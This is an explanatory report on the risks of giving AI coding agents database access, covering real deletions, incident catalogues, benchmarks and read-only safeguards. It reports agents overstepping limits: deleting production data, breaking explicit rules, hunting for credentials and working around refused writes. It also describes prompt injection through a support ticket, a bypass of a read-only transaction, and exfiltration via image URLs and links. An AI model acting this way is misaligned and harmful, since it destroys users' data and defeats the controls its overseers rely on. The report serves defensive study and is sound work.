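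This argument is strongest for DataTalks.Club and the Supabase website. Both developers knowingly gave an agent access to production, and Grigorev did so against the agent's advice. PocketOS chose to keep a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. But Railway admits that the easiest path through its product led to a token with more access than the work required, and Alvim largely agrees with Crane that customers should be able to limit tokens by operation. The agent's conduct also mattered, because it searched for credentials and put them to a new use. A script for managing domains could have used the same token for years without touching a volume.

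The argument is weakest for Replit. By design, its apps used a single database for development and live data, so SaaStr had not misconfigured anything. SaaStr's team could be blamed for not checking, but Replit aimed the product at people who don't write software and might not know to check.

Even where the argument holds, it does not justify write access by default. If the permissions were the mistake, better permissions would have prevented the damage, and a firmer instruction to the agent is a poor substitute. Expertise is not a reliable safeguard either. Grigorev teaches Terraform, and in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* recalls knowing it "well enough to feel comfortable". Grigorev also argues in the interview that limiting what an agent can reach matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

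## How often agents damage data

The four deletions show that agents can destroy production data, but not how often they do. Evidence on frequency comes from incident catalogues, which collect reported failures, and controlled tests, in which researchers give agents prepared tasks and count the runs that end badly.

### What a catalogue can count

An incident catalogue can't show how often agents damage data, because it includes only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and nobody counts the sessions in which an agent caused no harm. Thirty-two recorded data losses could come from a million sessions or from ten billion, and the risk per session would be ten thousand times higher in the first case.

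*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this limit applies to its own 487 records, which run to September 2026. It separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where somebody only showed that harm was possible.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
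| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to a vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Realised harm occurred in 38% of the records, but that share depends mostly on how many disclosures and demonstrations the collection includes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, the share was 24%. It rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues left out the ten sources that supplied the most records.

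Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built a catalogue more relevant to database access. They searched for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked each one against the most detailed source they could open. They corrected 76 of 253 records. In one case, an AI agent was blamed in a headline for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that people were responsible. They kept 199 incidents in which an action the agent chose caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Coding agents account for 67 of these, more than any other kind of agent.

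Of the 199 incidents, 72 caused real-world harm and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products already on sale. The other 38 came from vendors' evaluations and threat reports.

| Cause | Harm in the wild | Demonstrated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 62 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 2 | 76 |
| Another kind of attack | 8 | 12 |

Data loss was the most common harm in real-world incidents, with 32 cases compared with 10 of disclosure. By contrast, 44 of the 76 demonstrated injections disclosed data, and 27 changed a system without authorisation.

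The catalogue lists 63 incidents for 2025 and 136 for the first ten months of 2026. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Wider use of agents, more thorough reporting or more dangerous agents could explain this growth, but the catalogue can't separate these explanations.

### Accidents and attacks

The two catalogues differ on how much realised harm comes from accidents. Accidents make up 62 of the 72 real-world cases that Wang and colleagues recorded, but in the registry realised harm is split almost evenly between attacks and failures without an attacker. The registry has a wider scope that includes attacks on AI systems, harm done by people who acted on a model's output, and autonomous physical machines. The narrower catalogue is a better guide for the shop, whose developer wants to know what an agent will do with its access.

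Those 62 accidents matter when setting an agent's default access because no defence against attackers would have prevented them. A prompt-injection filter checks for planted instructions, and these cases had none. Removing the agent's permission to delete data guards against both accidental and malicious deletions.

Firmer instructions would probably not have helped much. Wang and colleagues assigned a root cause to each of the 72 incidents, and in only 7 was the cause that the agent broke an explicit rule from its user. In 23 cases the agent acted on the wrong target, such as a production database it mistook for a test one. In another 21 it took a high-impact action that would have required a confirmation or a limit in a human process. These labels are approximate. A language model that relabelled the 72 cases without seeing the first labels chose the same cause in 55.

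The count of two prompt injections in the wild may understate how common they are, because disclosure leaves the data intact and teams are less likely to notice and report it than a deletion. Injection can also damage data. Kaya and colleagues planted a support note that told automated assistants to delete every cancelled order. On the four SQL databases where agents usually read the note, they followed it in 35% to 48% of the trials in which they read it.

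### Rebuilding the incidents

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, in 108 replications, and ran five current models on them. Nearly every replication had a matched control, which was the same task without the hazard blamed in the original report.

In the replication of the Replit deletion, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search for executives. The project's automated tests recreate the executives table in the database specified in the settings file, which is the production database. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore wipes the live records. The agents did this in about half of the sessions. In the control, the tests used a temporary database, and the records remained intact in all 15 sessions.

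Across all the replications, the five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. Every model caused harm more often in replications without an attacker than in replications of prompt injection, though the rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash were close, at 29% and 28%. Tampered tools and packages led to harm more often than either, in 49% to 73% of sessions.

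The agents often failed to connect an ordinary action with its consequence. Wang and colleagues added a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its effect, for example that the tests drop the production database. The harm rate fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, the harm rate was between 83% and 98%, so this test evidently used cases in which the agents nearly always failed. The warning helps only a team that already knows about the hazard, and such a team could give its tests a separate database instead.

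Every test session contained a hazard, so these percentages don't measure the chance of an accident on an ordinary working day. Nobody has measured how many real sessions contain a hazard. If one session in 1,000 at the shop did, and the agent caused harm in a quarter of those (a rate in line with the replications), it would do damage in one session in 4,000.

### Tasks with hazards built in

Other tests have the same limitation. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 716 tasks in simulated software projects and checked the commands the models ran and the state they left behind. In 186 of the tasks, there was no attacker, and the model could meet a reasonable request in a safe way or a risky one, such as running a small migration or resetting the whole database. Models caused a violation in 68.3% of the runs on these tasks, excluding runs in which they made no progress. Across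 all the tasks, the rate ranged from 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 84.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

In a further 241 tasks, a README file, code comment or setting showed that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe. The violation rate was higher still, at 82.5%. This suggests that a note in the project is weak protection for production. But violations in SABER also include leaked information and overly broad file permissions, so the figures don't measure data loss alone.

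Kaya and colleagues measured data loss in 9,468 trials covering six small models and nine database engines. Many of the requests were ordinary, such as freeing disk space or clearing old test data out of staging. With the engines' default access, the four main models permanently lost protected production rows in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials. More than half of the trials with a loss (215 of 392) lost only a backup copy of the orders table. In most of those 215, the request was to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. When only original rows are counted, the range is 1.5% to 8.1%.

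One of their tasks closely resembles the shop's refund bug. A nightly revenue report kept failing because five orders had negative totals, and the agent had to get it working again. The agent deleted production orders in at least 19 of 612 trials. The repair looks successful once the report runs again, so nobody may notice the missing orders until the accounts fail to balance.

Repairing a live database is harder than any of these tasks. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 faults in running PostgreSQL databases with active workloads. Agents fixed the fault in 19.6% of 848 automated runs, but more than a third of those repairs broke a safety limit, so only 12.4% of runs ended in a safe repair. The best automated system made a safe repair in 17.9% of runs, compared with 93.4% for a human database administrator.

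### Writes that nobody requested

Agents sometimes write to a database when their task only requires reading. Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, ran four models on questions about a payments database that could be answered without changing the data, and kept all 6,416 transcripts. In two of the four conditions, the agent had an unrestricted SQL tool and either the schema alone or the schema and a long manual. In the other two, its prompt listed forbidden operations such as DELETE and UPDATE, and its tools would have rejected them. Ye counted the statements that would have changed the database.

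| Model | Schema only | Schema and manual | Forbidden operations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash | 27 | 92 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 166 statements came from 26 runs, less than 1% of the runs without rules. They were also less serious than the total suggests, because all 119 from GLM involved temporary tables, which disappear when the connection closes. Only two runs changed the database. In one, DeepSeek created a temporary table and lost it because the tool opened a new connection for every call. It worked out the reason and created permanent tables instead. Claude Sonnet 5 did much the same in the other. Both agents wanted to store intermediate results, and both still answered the question wrongly.

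The zeros in the last column seem to conflict with the Replit and PocketOS cases, in which agents broke explicit rules. This may be partly because Ye's agents could follow the rules easily, since they could hold an intermediate result inside a single query. The agents with rules also had different tools, so the rules may not be the only reason for the zeros. No agent with rules attempted a write, so the experiment didn't test whether the tools would have stopped one.

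The wording of a prompt also strongly affects how often coding agents overstep. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave agents harmless tasks and counted actions that went beyond the request, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of scenarios when the prompt left out what it was authorised to do, and in none of the same scenarios when the prompt included a sentence stating this. Developers seldom spell out such limits when they ask for a bug fix, so 17.1% is probably closer to the rate in normal use.

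*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed this with 10,000 runs that combined four coding agents with five models. Agents went beyond the task in 19.51% of runs. The rate ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5. The software around the model accounted for 56% of the explained variation between agent-model pairs and the model for 21%, so a team that compares only models misses the larger factor.

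The SNARE figures overstate what a team would see in normal use. SNARE focused its runs on scenarios that had already caused trouble and added pressure to the prompts. It also counted any file the agent added or removed without being asked, even a stray note. The ranking of the agents is also unsettled. OpenHands was the worst of the four in SNARE, but *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, reports that OpenHands overstepped much less than the other three in the earlier study.

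### Knowing what a write will touch

An agent can stay within its task and still damage data by misjudging which records a statement will affect. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MongoDB, a database that stores flexible documents instead of table rows. Each model saw a few documents and a filter, and had to list exactly which documents the filter would match.

If the shop kept its orders in MongoDB, the filter `{refunded_cents: null}` would match orders in which that field is null and orders that don't have the field at all. An agent that used this filter to delete faulty records could remove every order placed before the shop began recording refunds.

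Each of the 300 test items combined three or four such rules. GPT-5.5 answered 92.1% of them correctly, Claude Opus 4.8 85.1%, DeepSeek's reasoning model 72.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70.1%. The three models that had written the items answered 10% to 31% of their own items incorrectly, so a model that can write a filter may still be wrong about what it does. The items were deliberately difficult, so everyday filters should cause fewer errors.

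A model that underestimates how many records a deletion will match can delete records it didn't predict, while one that overestimates may hold off on a safe deletion. Opus 4.8 underestimated the number of matches in 63% of its errors, or roughly 9% of all items, compared with about 1% of all items for GPT-5.5.

Models did much better when they could run the filter as a search first. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 got every item right. Gemini got 92.1% right, because on 28% of the items it never ran a filter that matched the one it had received. A preview protects the data only if the deletion uses exactly the same filter.

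### Small error rates and many writes

Even a very reliable agent can be likely to damage something if it writes often enough. Suppose the shop lets its agent correct refunds and update orders, and the agent makes 50 writes a day. If each write has the same chance *p* of damaging data, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one damaging write in *n* writes is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

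The agent makes 1,500 writes in a 30-day month and 18,250 in a year. The error rates below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real rate.

| Chance of damage per write | Expected damaging writes in a year | Chance of at least one in a month | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8 | 14% | 84% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18 | 1.5% | 17% |

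An agent that gets 1 write in 10,000 wrong will therefore probably damage the shop's data within a year. To keep the yearly chance of damage below 1%, the error rate would have to be under about 1 in 1.8 million writes.

The weakest assumption is that errors are independent. When Kaya and colleagues repeated a task with different random seeds, the outcome (permanent loss or not) was the same in 94% to 96% of cases, so an agent that mishandles one refund will probably mishandle the next one of the same kind. If the shop's errors came in runs of 100, an average rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean only about a 2% chance of any damage in a year, but that damage would affect 100 writes.

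The calculation also treats all damaging writes alike, whether they spoil one order or the whole table. Unlike the error rate, permissions can limit how much data the worst mistake damages.

Testing can't easily show that an agent is reliable enough. Wang and colleagues point out that 30 sessions without harm are compatible with a harm rate of about 11%. By a standard rule of thumb, it would take more than five million error-free writes to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1.8 million.

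### Whether newer models do better

Newer models avoid some of the recorded mistakes. In 51 of the replications, none of the five current models reproduced the harm, but older or weaker models did so in 23 of those 51 with the same set-up. Wang and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the 63 replications compared, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, against 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. The comparison leaves out 45 replications, 30 of them because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

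Other results show less clear progress. In SABER, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a violation rate of 79.6%, compared with 72.4% for the older V3. It also got stuck less often, and Hu and colleagues suggest that a more capable agent gets far enough into a task to do more harm. Model size made only a modest difference. The violation rate was 78.6% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model they tested and 73.4% for the largest. Kaya and colleagues found no clear effect of size among the small models they tested.

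None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, which may do considerably better. But teams tend to give more work to a model they trust. If the shop's next agent is half as likely to damage data with each write but makes twice as many writes, the expected number of damaging writes stays the same.

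## Read-only access and how it is enforced

A team that can't tell how often its agent would damage data can stop it from writing at all. The shop would lose little, since the agent could still find the wrongly refunded orders and a developer could run the correction. Read-only access means that no statement the agent sends can change stored data. If the database would carry out a deletion the agent sent, the agent doesn't have read-only access, even if it has never deleted anything.

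Developers and vendors use the term for five different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who enforces it | What would have to fail |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | the model | the model ignores the instruction or doesn't recognise that a command writes |
| A filter that rejects certain SQL words | the tool, such as an MCP server | a write is worded in a way the filter misses |
| A read-only transaction opened by the tool | the database, until the transaction ends | the agent's own SQL ends the transaction |
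| A role without write permission | the database | somebody grants too much, or a function runs with another role's permissions |
| A replica that can't accept writes | the replica's database server | the agent reaches the main database, or the replica takes its place |

### Instructions and filters

An instruction not to write can make writes less frequent, as it may have done in Ye's tests, but it doesn't change what the database accepts, as PocketOS's experience showed.

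A filter checks the SQL before the tool passes it to the database. AWS Labs' *Amazon Aurora Postgres MCP Server* describes a blocklist that rejects queries if they contain keywords such as INSERT, UPDATE or DROP, commands that change the session's settings, or certain risky functions. AWS Labs warns that the blocklist is "not a security boundary", because unusual quoting or a function from a new extension may get past it.

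An allowlist accepts only the commands on it. Microsoft has a query tool for its hosted MySQL databases that allows only a single SELECT statement. This is safer than a blocklist because the tool rejects even commands its designers didn't think of. But a SELECT can call a function that writes data, and the function's name doesn't show whether it does.

### Read-only transactions that agents could end

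PostgreSQL can open a transaction as read-only and refuse writes until it ends. Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, released in November 2024, relied on this. For each query, it opened a read-only transaction, ran the agent's SQL and rolled the transaction back.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how an agent could bypass the read-only transaction in a PostgreSQL MCP server. The server's database library accepted several statements in one string, so the first statement could end the transaction. PostgreSQL, which had enforced the read-only transaction correctly until then, ran the remaining statements with all the permissions of the connection's role. The server's rollback came too late to undo them.

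An outside researcher reported the flaw eight days after the release. Datadog reported it again in April 2025 and supplied a patch. Zed Industries, which makes a code editor, applied the patch to its own version within days. Anthropic fixed the source code on 29 May and archived the server the same day. The published package still lacked the fix in August, when the flawed version was getting about 21,000 downloads a week.

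The patch sends each query as a prepared statement, which in PostgreSQL can contain only one SQL statement. It also closes the connection after every call. The old server reused connections, so a change to one session's settings could affect the next user. Datadog Security Labs showed that an attacker could cut a connection's query time limit to one millisecond, making almost every query on it fail until the server replaced the connection. A restricted role would have blocked unauthorised writes but not this attack, because any role can change its own session's time limit.

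Xata, a database company, had the same flaw in its server. According to Node.js Security's *SQL Injection and Bypassing "Read-Only" Mode in Xata's MCP Server*, the maintainers removed the server's code from the project after receiving the report.

Neither report describes a real attack. An agent might also find the bypass on its own if it treated a refused write as an obstacle to work around, as agents sometimes did in the trials by Kaya and colleagues.

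### Hard cases for roles and replicas

A role without write permission is stronger, because the database checks every statement against the role's grants, whichever tool sent it. An agent with such a role may still be able to write through a function. Suppose the shop's staff use a function, issue_refund, to record refunds in the orders table. PostgreSQL normally runs a function with the caller's permissions, so the agent would get an error if it called this one. But a developer can set the function to run with its owner's permissions instead, and PostgreSQL lets every role call a new function unless somebody revokes that right. The agent could then record a refund with a SELECT.

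That role is not read-only under the definition. The shop can revoke the agent's right to call the function. A read-only transaction would also stop the write, whoever owned the function, so both protections are worth having.

Other functions disrupt the service without changing stored data. Node.js Security points out that a SELECT can call a built-in function that ends another connection. In PostgreSQL, an ordinary role can end only its own connections and those of roles it belongs to. An agent with its own role can therefore disconnect only itself, but one that shares the application's role could disconnect the shop's website.

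A heavy query can do damage even if it is read-only. If the agent pairs every order with every support ticket, the database may be busy for minutes while customers wait to pay. A light query can also cause trouble if the agent leaves its transaction open. The transaction keeps a lock on each table it has read, and that lock conflicts with most schema changes. A change to the orders table would have to wait, and customers' queries would queue behind it.

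Some tools limit heavy queries. MongoDB's MCP server has a setting that requires queries to use an index (a lookup structure that avoids searching every record), but it is off by default. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists a default time limit of 30 seconds for the read-only SQL tool.

A replica moves most of this load to another server. A PostgreSQL replica rejects every write to its tables, even from a superuser, and nothing in the agent's session can change that. The agent still needs a restricted role, because the replica normally has the same roles and passwords as the main database, and the agent's credential will also work on the main database if the agent finds the address. The replica also starts accepting writes if the main database fails and the team promotes the replica to replace it.

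The last hard case is an agent that has a read-only database role but also holds the hosting provider's API token, which still lets it delete the whole database. Calling this agent "read-only" is misleading because the term describes only its database connection.

Vendors' read-only settings differ in what they restrict. Supabase's read-only mode runs SQL as a read-only user and disables the tools that pause projects, apply migrations or delete branches. On Neon, the role a customer chooses for the agent's SQL doesn't restrict the tools that manage projects and branches, so Neon advises using read-only mode as well.

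### A read-only role for the shop

The role for the refund task needs permission to connect, permission to read one table and some limits on its queries:

```sql
CREATE ROLE refund_reader LOGIN PASSWORD '...' CONNECTION LIMIT 2;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO refund_reader;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO refund_reader;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO refund_reader;

-- Starting settings for each session
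ALTER ROLE refund_reader SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
ALTER ROLE refund_reader SET statement_timeout = '5s';
ALTER ROLE refund_reader SET idle_in_transaction_session_timeout = '10s';

-- Rights that every role may have by default
REVOKE CREATE ON SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;
REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION issue_refund(bigint, integer) FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION issue_refund(bigint, integer) TO shop_app;
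```

The first group limits the agent to two open connections and to reading orders. The second makes transactions read-only, cancels any statement that runs for more than five seconds and closes any connection that leaves a transaction open and idle for ten seconds.

The third group matters because PostgreSQL gives some rights to PUBLIC, meaning every role. In databases created before version 15, any role can create tables in the public schema, even one granted only SELECT. The last two lines revoke everyone's right to run issue_refund, then grant it to the shop's own application. The shop would need to do the same for any other function that writes with its owner's permissions.

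AWS Labs gives a similar example, but its role has no time limit and can read every table in the schema, including tables that developers add later. In PostgreSQL, the read-only setting is only a default that the session can switch off, although a comment in the example says that it forces read-only transactions. The two time limits are also defaults that the session can switch off.

These settings therefore protect the shop from a careless query but not from an agent that follows planted instructions. The grants and the connection limit hold in both cases, because the role can't change them. If the shop needs a time limit that the agent can't override, an administrator can schedule a job that ends the agent's long-running queries.

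### What vendors ship

Most of the large vendors' MCP servers allow writes by default. MongoDB says that its server does and recommends turning on read-only mode. AWS is the main exception, because its servers for Aurora PostgreSQL and Aurora DSQL reject writes until the customer sets a flag. Microsoft's SQL MCP Server doesn't accept SQL from the agent.

The table shows the vendors' documentation as of December 2026. Neon last updated its page on 6 November.

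| Server | Read-only unless changed? | Advice on production |
|---|---|---|
| Supabase | no | don't connect; use read-only mode if real data is unavoidable |
| Neon | no | never connect agents to production databases |
| AWS Labs, Aurora PostgreSQL | yes | no separate advice; use a role with minimal permissions |
| MongoDB | no | read-only database access recommended |
| Google Cloud, Cloud SQL | no; the main address offers a writing tool and a read-only tool | no ban; use a separate identity for agents |
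| Microsoft, SQL MCP Server | no, but a role needs permission for each operation | described as ready for production |

A safe default helps only if the setup instructions keep it. The sample configuration from AWS Labs includes the flag that allows writes, so a developer who copies it gets a server that can write, unless they see the note further down about removing the flag. The database company Couchbase also ships a safe default. According to its *Read-Only Mode* (2026), the mode is on unless the customer turns it off.

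It can be hard to find out what a read-only mode does, and accounts of the one in Neon's MCP server differ. A copy of Neon's instructions from February 2026 on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, says that the mode removed some tools but let the SQL tool run any statement, including DELETE. An undated post on Neon's blog says that writes fail with a read-only transaction error. Neon's current documentation says that the mode restricts the server to read operations but doesn't explain how the SQL tool rejects a write. A customer who gives the agent a restricted role doesn't have to rely on the mode to block writes.

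An agent offered a read-only tool may still use one that can write. In an example from Google Cloud, a user asks for shoes priced above $100, and the agent answers with the tool that can also write. For login errors, the read-only tool's reference suggests giving the user more database roles, such as cloudsqlsuperuser, an administrator's role. At the main address, the agent also has the tool that grants these roles.

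With Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, the agent names a table and a filter, and the server writes the SQL. Microsoft says it does this because models make subtle mistakes in complex queries. Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server* lists separate tools for creating, reading, updating and deleting records, all on by default. Updating or deleting a record requires its key, so the agent can't empty a table with one call. It also can't alter the schema.

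Microsoft suggests switching off deletion in production. This limits the worst mistake, but it isn't read-only access, because the agent can still update data and run any stored procedure (a program kept in the database) it has permission to run. The setup guide's example permission also allows the anonymous role to perform every operation, and a local agent gets that role unless someone chooses another.

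Microsoft's previous server was less restrictive. *Introducing MSSQL MCP Server (Preview)* (Vijayraghavan, 2025) describes a tool for dropping tables and a read-only setting that was off by default. *Azure SQL MCP Server* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Strac, reports that Microsoft withdrew this server as unsafe in June 2026.

The vendors disagree most about production. MongoDB accepts read-only access there for analysis, reporting and debugging, while Neon and Supabase tell customers not to give agents access to production at all. MongoDB's advice is reasonable protection against damage if the role is properly restricted and heavy queries run on a replica. But Neon and Supabase are also worried about personal data, and an agent with a read-only role can disclose every row it can read.

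## Full read access and how data gets out

The first argument for letting an agent read every table, row and column is that reading doesn't change any data. The developer who runs the agent can often read the same tables anyway. Narrower access also takes work to set up, and it may hide the row the agent needs to diagnose a fault.

This argument mostly holds for damage. It holds for disclosure only if the agent follows instructions only from its user, the data it reads goes nowhere else, and answers that are harmless separately are also harmless together.

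### Instructions in a support ticket

In July 2025, the security company General Analysis showed how a support ticket could make a coding agent leak private data from a database. The software developer Simon Willison describes the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. It follows the same pattern as the support-ticket example in Supabase's documentation. Text in the ticket told the agent, Cursor, to copy a private table of integration tokens into the ticket, and a developer triggered the attack just by asking Cursor for the latest tickets. Cursor could read the token table because it connected through Supabase's MCP server under service_role, a role exempt from the database's row-level restrictions.

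A month earlier, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had described the three conditions for such a theft. The agent can access private data, it reads text that an attacker can influence, and it can send data out. Users often create all three conditions by connecting several tools, but Supabase's server could meet them by itself.

Read-only mode would have blocked this theft, because Cursor could not have written to the ticket. Willison still sees "enormous risk" in a read-only connection, because data can get out in almost limitless other ways. If the agent has a tool that can request web pages, it can put stolen values in the address it requests. It can also put them in the address of an image, which the attacker's server receives when the developer's chat window loads the image, or in a link that the developer clicks. The shop's coding agent has a shell, so it may be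 able to make web requests without any extra tool.

The shop could remove one of the other conditions instead. The refund_reader role can read only the orders table, which contains no names, addresses or messages from customers. An agent limited to that role can leak little from the database and won't find an attacker's instructions there, though it might still find some on a web page.

Supabase replied in September with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which points out that no customer data had been reported leaked through MCP. This fits the wider record, in which demonstrated injections far outnumber those found in the wild. Supabase also maintains that MCP doesn't bypass row-level security, because the database still enforces it, though it concedes that the server was running with higher privileges in this case. The claim is technically correct, but row-level security doesn't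 protect the customer here because its restrictions don't apply to service_role.

Supabase had already tried several defences. Its server wraps query results in a warning not to follow instructions in the data, and engineers tested this on weaker models, which are easier to fool. They also experimented with using models to look for dangerous content. Supabase reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It also warns that users will tire of approving each tool call by hand, and that part of a malicious call may be hidden off screen.

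For companies that build their own agents, Supabase suggests a design called CaMeL. One model plans the work and controls the tools, while a second, quarantined model handles untrusted text. An instruction injected into a ticket then can't determine the next database query. The design is harder to use when the right next step depends on the ticket's contents.

### Where a row goes after the agent reads it

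Data can also leave the database without an attacker. Suppose the shop's agent is looking into a complaint and reads the row for customer 7, which contains a name, email address and home address. Copies of that row can end up in several places.

| Place | How the row gets there | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | the agent's software sends it in a prompt | the provider, within the limits of its contract |
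| Logs | tools record queries and sometimes their results | people who run or monitor the systems |
| Saved transcript | the agent's software keeps the session so that work can resume | anyone who can open the developer's files or receives the transcript |
| Agent memory | the agent saves a note for later tasks | people who use the agent later |
| Finished work | the agent includes it in a report, file or email | the readers |

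The provider usually receives the row more than once because the row stays in the agent's context. If the agent reads the row at the third step of a twenty-step task, it is in the next 17 prompts unless the software trims them. A team that runs the model on its own machines avoids sending the row to a provider, but the other copies remain.

Supabase recommends logging all MCP queries, which helps a team find out what an agent did. But a query that looks up customer 7 by email contains the email address, so the log needs protecting too. Agent memory lasts longer than a single task, and *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing loop of privacy loss in agents with memory. If the shop deletes customer 7's row from the database, these copies remain.

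An agent can disclose data by mistake in the work it delivers. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a patient's healthcare records, which the agent can't find, so it returns another patient's. In another example, a user tells an agent to upload a file to GitHub, and the agent uploads it even though it contains a secret key. Read-only access to the database would not have prevented either disclosure.

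### Two permitted totals

Companies often let staff see totals but not individual figures. Suppose the shop's agent is allowed to report refunds only for groups of at least ten customers. A colleague asks for the average refund to customers in one town, then for the average among the ones in that town who joined before November.

| Group | Customers | Average refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the town | 14 | $165 | $2,310 |
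| Those who joined before November | 13 | $145 | $1,885 |

Both answers follow the rule, but only one customer is in the first group and not in the second, so that customer's refunds must total $2,310 − $1,885 = $425. Anyone who knows which customer joined in November can link that refund total to them.

This is called differencing. If *S*(*A*) is the total for a group *A*, and *i* is one of its members, then

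*S*(*A*) − *S*(*A* without *i*) = the figure for *i*

Raising the minimum group size to 100 wouldn't help, because groups of 101 and 100 can also differ by one person. The leak can also be accidental, since two colleagues could ask one question each and put both answers in the same report. Ang and colleagues give the example of a department's travel expenses, totalled once with everybody and once without a particular employee.

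Subtracting totals is only one way to do this. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), which studies querying databases in ordinary language, also describes trying one identifier after another and noting which ones return a result. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, point out that someone barred from seeing salaries can estimate them from hourly wages and hours worked. An agent makes such inferences easier because it can run many queries and do the arithmetic without its user planning them. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) treats this as one of the differences between data agent security and ordinary database security.

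### Smaller permissions

PostgreSQL offers three ways to give an agent less than full read access. Column permissions limit which columns a role can read. A view is a saved query that a role can read as if it were a table. Row-level security limits which rows each role can see, using a rule attached to the table.

Suppose the shop has a bug that affects only customer 7, as in Upsun's example of an account with an unusual history. The developer can give a role called bug_agent all three kinds of limited access:

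```sql
-- Columns: which customer wrote a ticket, but not the text
GRANT SELECT (id, customer_id) ON support_tickets TO bug_agent;

-- A view: refund totals for groups of at least ten customers
CREATE VIEW refund_totals AS
  SELECT status, sum(refunded_cents) AS refunded_cents
  FROM orders
  GROUP BY status
  HAVING count(DISTINCT customer_id) >= 10;
GRANT SELECT ON refund_totals TO bug_agent;

-- Rows: customer 7's orders only
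CREATE POLICY account_7 ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO bug_agent USING (customer_id = 7);
CREATE POLICY shop_app_all ON orders
  TO shop_app USING (true);
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO bug_agent;
```

The policy for shop_app keeps the website working. Once row-level security is on, an ordinary role without a policy sees no rows at all.

Each method has gaps. Column permissions work only if somebody knows which columns are sensitive, and a free-text column such as `message` can contain anything. In PostgreSQL, a query for a forbidden column fails with an error. Fei and Yang note that some other systems can silently hide the values instead, which is harder to debug. An agent might mistake the blanks for real data and report a wrong figure.

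A view is useful only for questions its author anticipated. It also normally reads the underlying table with the view owner's permissions. This lets bug_agent see totals for all customers even though it can read only one customer's orders, but a carelessly written view could expose the whole table in the same way.

Row-level security doesn't apply to superusers, to roles marked as exempt or, normally, to the table's owner. An agent that connects under one of these roles can read every row, as Cursor could in the Supabase demonstration. Some web applications store the current customer's ID in a session setting and use it in their row-level security rules. An agent that can run its own SQL can change that setting and read another customer's rows.

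An agent can also run under its user's own identity, as OpenAI's data agent does. Supabase has a separate MCP server that lets an app's own users connect. Running the agent as the user stops a junior analyst from using it to see data they couldn't otherwise open. It does much less against prompt injection, because the attacker gets the permissions of whoever asked the question. The shop's support staff can look up any customer, so an instruction in a ticket could make their agent do the same.

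### Leaving the limits to the model

A team could instead connect the agent with a powerful role and list the user's permissions in the prompt. Fei and Yang tested whether models follow such lists. They took three existing collections of questions about databases, had a language model invent plausible roles for each database, and had experts check the roles. This produced 21,502 pairs of a question and a role. Each model received the question and the role's permissions, and had to write a permitted query or refuse.

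The violation rate is the share of all questions on which a model broke the role's limits or answered when it should have refused. LiveSQLBench, the hardest collection, imitates work in large companies.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning version | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
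| Snowflake Arctic R1 7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

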